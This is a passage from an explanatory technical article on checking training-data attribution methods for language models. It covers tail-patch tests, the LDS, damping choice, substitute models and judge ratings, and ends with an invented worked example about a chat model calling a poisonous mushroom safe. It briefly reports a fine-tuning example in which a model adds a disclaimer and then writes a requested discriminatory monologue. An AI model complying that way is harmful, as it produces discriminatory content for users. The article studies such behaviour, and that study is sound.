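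Larger steps weaken the bias more because the first-order approximation stops working. The next term in the expansion is $-\frac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\nabla\ell(z)^\top H_q\nabla\ell(z)$, where $H_q$ is the curvature of the query's loss. This term grows with the square of the step. Suppose the first term is 0.04 and the second is −0.01, for a total gain of 0.03. With a gradient five times as long, the terms are 0.20 and −0.25, so training on the document lowers the query's probability. Repeating the test at half the learning rate shows whether the first-order term dominates. If the gain also halves, the test is still mostly measuring a gradient product.

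A comparison with random documents is useful because almost any text in the right format might raise the query's probability a little. Dagli and colleagues report lift, which they define as the change in log-probability from the attributed documents minus the change from random ones. They count negative values as success, but by their definition a negative lift would mean that random documents raised the query's probability more, so they may have measured loss instead.

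### Does the test agree with retraining?

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses tail-patch scores for open-ended text, which has no single correct source, and checks them by retraining without the top-ranked documents. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) make a wider comparison in *LoRIF*. LoRIF, a more compact version of LoGra, stores each projected gradient matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, and the space this saves allows larger projections.

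They calculated both the LDS and the tail-patch score for several attribution methods, some in several settings, on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The training data were 232,585 sequences from WikiText-103, and the 487 queries came from its validation set. For the LDS, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. They describe the alignment between the two scores as strong and linear, with RepSim furthest from the line, but do not report a correlation coefficient in the text.

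The table shows the LDS on GPT-2 next to tail-patch scores on OLMo-3-7B, which was too large for an LDS. For LoRIF and LoGra, it gives the highest reported values:

| Method | LDS, GPT-2 | Tail-patch (%), OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | not run |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| RepSim | 0.01 | 0.14 |

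The tail-patch figures come from a variant that *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes, in which the model takes a single step on one batch of the top documents. With plain gradient descent and a small step, this gives the same result as averaging separate steps, so batching doesn't remove the bias. Because the original training settings were impractical for such large models, Li, Le and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand, using batches of 8 documents for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, so scores from different models aren't comparable.

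#### Does the bias explain RepSim?

Li, Le and colleagues suspect that RepSim is the exception because it doesn't use gradients and so doesn't pick the documents that would change the weights most. Their explanation is close to the bias described above, which would make RepSim's tail-patch score too low for its LDS.

The tail-patch test's bias can't explain RepSim's LDS of only 0.01, because the LDS involves no gradient step on the retrieved documents. Since RepSim did badly on the LDS too, its position off the line doesn't show that tail-patch underrates an accurate method. The two tests also cover different parts of the ranking, so RepSim could be off the line because its top few documents are better or worse than the rest.

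A better test of the bias would use a representation-space method that predicts the results of retraining well. One such method is AirRep, the encoder trained on retraining results, which had a higher average LDS than LoGra on fine-tuned models. If AirRep's tail-patch scores fell well below the line, the bias would be the likely cause.

The dot product looks like an example of the bias. Its LDS on GPT-2 was 18% of LoGra's, but its tail-patch score on OLMo-3-7B was 75% of LoGra's. The models and settings differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

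All the other methods in the comparison are gradient methods, and many of the points are probably the same method with different amounts of compression. The alignment therefore supports using tail-patch to choose between versions of LoGra or LoRIF on a large model, but only weakly supports using it to compare gradients with hidden states. Tail-patch and LDS can also rank gradient methods differently. On Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar had a slightly higher tail-patch score than the LoGra formula (0.90 against 0.85), while LoGra had the higher LDS on GPT-2. TrackStar's curvature correction was designed for those factual queries, which may explain the difference.

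### Does the method agree with itself?

A method is unreliable if its rankings change for no good reason, so stability is an easy first check. Ideally, we would score the same query and documents with two models that differ only in their random seed. If the model is too large to retrain, we can change the random projection or use a neighbouring checkpoint instead.

Changing the projection isolates errors caused by compression. Comparing checkpoints also picks up real changes in the model. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked fact-stating documents higher as pretraining went on, so two distant checkpoints should give different rankings even if the scores are computed exactly. Comparing seeds has a similar problem, because a document may really have had more effect in one run than in another. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* makes a related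 criticism of the LDS, that it evaluates scores for a type of model and training procedure instead of one particular checkpoint.

Stability says nothing about validity. BM25 gives the same ranking for every seed and checkpoint because it never uses the model.

#### How noise limits agreement between methods

Self-agreement also sets a limit on how strongly two different methods can correlate. The earlier correction for retraining noise involved noise on one side only, but here both rankings are noisy. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the correlations between two independent runs of each method, and $r$ the correlation the methods would have without noise. If their errors are independent, then

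$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{a_1a_2}$$

If a method's noise has the same variance as its signal, its self-agreement is 0.5. Two such methods that measure the same thing would therefore correlate at only 0.5. Averaging each method over four independent runs would raise their correlation to 0.8.

But noise alone is unlikely to explain the negligible correlation between gradients and embeddings. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.05, $\sqrt{a_1a_2}$ would have to be about 0.06. The embedding scores don't vary between seeds, so their self-agreement is 1, and the self-agreement of the gradient scores would have to be only 0.004.

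### Choosing settings without retraining

A method can be stable and still have poor settings. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much the damping constant $\lambda$ affects the LDS, also propose a way to choose it from the trained model alone. Let $g$ be the gradient of the query's margin, and let $F$ be a stand-in for the curvature, the average product of each training gradient with itself. They calculate

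$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g$$

They average $\xi$ over some queries and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

$\xi$ is the weighted average of $1/(\text{curvature}+\lambda)$ over the directions of curvature, divided by the root mean square of the same quantity. When $\lambda$ is very large, $1/(\text{curvature}+\lambda)$ is nearly the same in every direction, so $\xi$ is close to 1 and the influence function ranks documents much as the gradient dot product does. When $\lambda$ is tiny, a few flat directions can dominate the score and push $\xi$ towards 0. Setting $\xi$ to 0.5 is therefore a compromise between ignoring curvature and relying on it too much.

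The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ improves a version of the LDS based on Pearson's correlation as long as another quantity is larger than $\xi$. Calculating that quantity requires retrained models, so they replace it with 0.5. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

They tested the rule on six combinations of data, model and projection size, covering handwritten digits, photographs and piano music. The chosen $\lambda$ generally did much better than $\lambda = 0$ and was often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although they had derived it for a different influence function. None of the six combinations used a language model, and the rule doesn't help choose layers, projection size or a checkpoint.

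Settings can also interact. Park and colleagues were puzzled that TRAK sometimes did worse with a larger projection, but Wang and colleagues found that the larger projection did better once they tuned $\lambda$. Tail-patch scores would be a poor way to choose $\lambda$, because with small, plain gradient steps they are higher when $\lambda$ is very large, which removes the curvature correction.

### Testing on a smaller model first

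If we can't retrain the full model, we can measure the LDS on a smaller one and hope the result carries over. Most of the evidence is about whether attribution scores from a small model predict how a larger model responds to changes in its data, which is a related but different question.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* calculated TRAK scores on various substitute models and compared them with 50 retrained copies of the target:

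| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |

TinyResNet was a better substitute for the image classifier ResNet-9 than the much larger ResNet-18 was, so a similar design mattered more than a similar size. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

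GPT-2 worked as a substitute without having seen the data. Scores from the pretrained model had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned one. This suggests that the scores depend largely on general features of the text, and only partly on what the target model learned from it.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models of different sizes in consistent ways. It used small models' attribution scores to choose training data for a larger one, and tested the result on two language benchmarks. AirRep's transfer to larger models also suggests this consistency.

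#### What may not carry over

Even if scores transfer from a small model to a large one, the best method on the small model may not be the best on the large one. In the pretraining comparison with STRIDE, for example, the ranking of LoGra and GTE embeddings reversed on the largest model.

Settings may not transfer between model sizes either. Chang and colleagues tried projections of up to 65,536 dimensions. By then, the gains from larger projections had begun to level off for their models with 154 million and one billion weights. Results for the model with eight billion weights were still improving, and only memory limits stopped the team from going further.

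Tests also need a realistic number of candidate documents. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 when each query came with 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. This failure would not have shown up in a test with a small model and a small corpus.

Smaller experiments allow more careful measurements. Li, Le and colleagues trained 2,550 GPT-2 models on 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one. Averaged over seeds, the leave-one-out effects had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGra's. Removing single examples can therefore be informative at this scale, although it usually isn't with only one run per removal.

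### Asking people or models to judge relevance

Another common check is to read the top-ranked documents or have a language model rate them. Li, Le and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the top training example for each of 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF averaged 3.04, RepSim 2.83 and LoGra 2.49.

These ratings measure topical fit. RepSim did better than LoGra on them, but its tail-patch score was about a quarter of LoGra's. Li, Le and colleagues conclude that documents can look related without affecting the model. That is probably true, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the tail-patch test favours LoGra by construction.

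Low ratings are still useful as a warning. The judge found LoGra's top example completely irrelevant for 32% of the queries. Some of these examples may have had an effect through their format or style, and others may be noise. For the query "Cadillac was formed in the city of", TrackStar's top passage was about a podcast on nineties nostalgia. Comparing a tail-patch step on such a passage with steps on random passages would help distinguish the two cases.

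### When is agreement evidence?

Two methods choosing the same documents may be a sign that both are right, but this inference assumes that their errors are independent. For example, if two equally accurate methods have independent errors and correlate with each other at 0.8, each would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$ with the true effects.

Now suppose both methods also respond to answer format, which in this example is unrelated to the true effects. If the true effects contribute a variance of 1 to each method's scores, format contributes 3, and independent noise contributes 1, the methods still correlate at $(1+3)/5=0.8$, but each correlates with the true effects at only $1/\sqrt5=0.45$. Most of their agreement comes from a shared bias towards format.

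Li, Le and colleagues searched OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data for examples that both LoRIF and LoGra ranked first for many queries but that RepSim didn't retrieve. One example paired a request for a discriminatory monologue, presented as fiction, with a response that added a disclaimer and then complied. It ranked first for queries on other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer before complying and reused this pattern elsewhere.

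That is plausible, but the agreement between LoRIF and LoGra adds little support because LoRIF is built on LoGra and both use projected gradients from the same checkpoint. A search for examples that rank first for many queries will also tend to find examples with unusually large gradients, like those that ranked at the top regardless of the query in the BERT experiments.

Agreement between gradients and hidden states is better evidence, because these methods have fewer steps in common. But they can still share a reliance on wording. One way to check is to calculate their partial correlation, which removes what BM25 can predict from both. If they correlate at 0.4 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with BM25, the partial correlation is

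$$\frac{0.4-0.6\times0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.6^2)}}=0.06$$

Almost all of the agreement then comes from shared wording, so the second method adds almost no independent evidence. The documents with the same wording may still be the influential ones.

When two methods disagree, at least one is wrong if they rank the same documents by the same quantity and differ by more than noise can explain. But both can be right if they were designed to find different things. For example, BM25 might find a page that states where Carleton College is, while TrackStar might find one that makes "USA" a more likely answer to any question about where something is.

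### An order of checks for one query

Suppose a chat model with 70 billion weights tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The developer has the 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and wants to know which ones made this answer more likely. The results below are invented.

1. **Decide what to claim.** Here the claim is that further training on an example would make the answer more likely. The developer therefore ranks by signed scores and uses the model's actual response as the query.
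2. **Choose the method on a smaller model.** The developer fine-tunes a small model of the same design on random halves of the data and picks the gradient method with the highest LDS. The $\xi=0.5$ rule then gives a starting value for the damping constant on the large model.
3. **Score the examples twice.** With two different random projections, the scores correlate at 0.8, and seven examples are in both top tens. The developer keeps these seven.
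4. **Try unrelated queries.** Two of the seven also rank in the top ten for questions about tax and football. They probably have unusually large gradients, so the developer sets them aside.
5. **Run the tail-patch test with controls.** Separate steps on the remaining five raise the answer's log-probability by 0.05 on average. Steps on random examples of the same length and format raise it by 0.01, so format explains about a fifth of the gain. The developer also tests BM25's and RepSim's top five, and checks that the five examples don't raise the probability of unrelated answers just as much.
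6. **Compare with hidden states.** RepSim ranks two of the five highly, but so does BM25. Both examples name the mushroom, so RepSim's agreement adds little.
7. **Read the examples.** Two describe the mushroom as edible, and three give confident advice about other wild plants. The last three might have taught the model to reassure users, which the developer can test with a new question about a different plant.

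These results would support the claim in the first step. They would not show that the model would have given a safe answer without the five examples, because other examples could have taught it the same mistake. If the small model makes the same mistake, the developer could test this by removing the five examples and any similar ones from the small model's data and fine-tuning it again.
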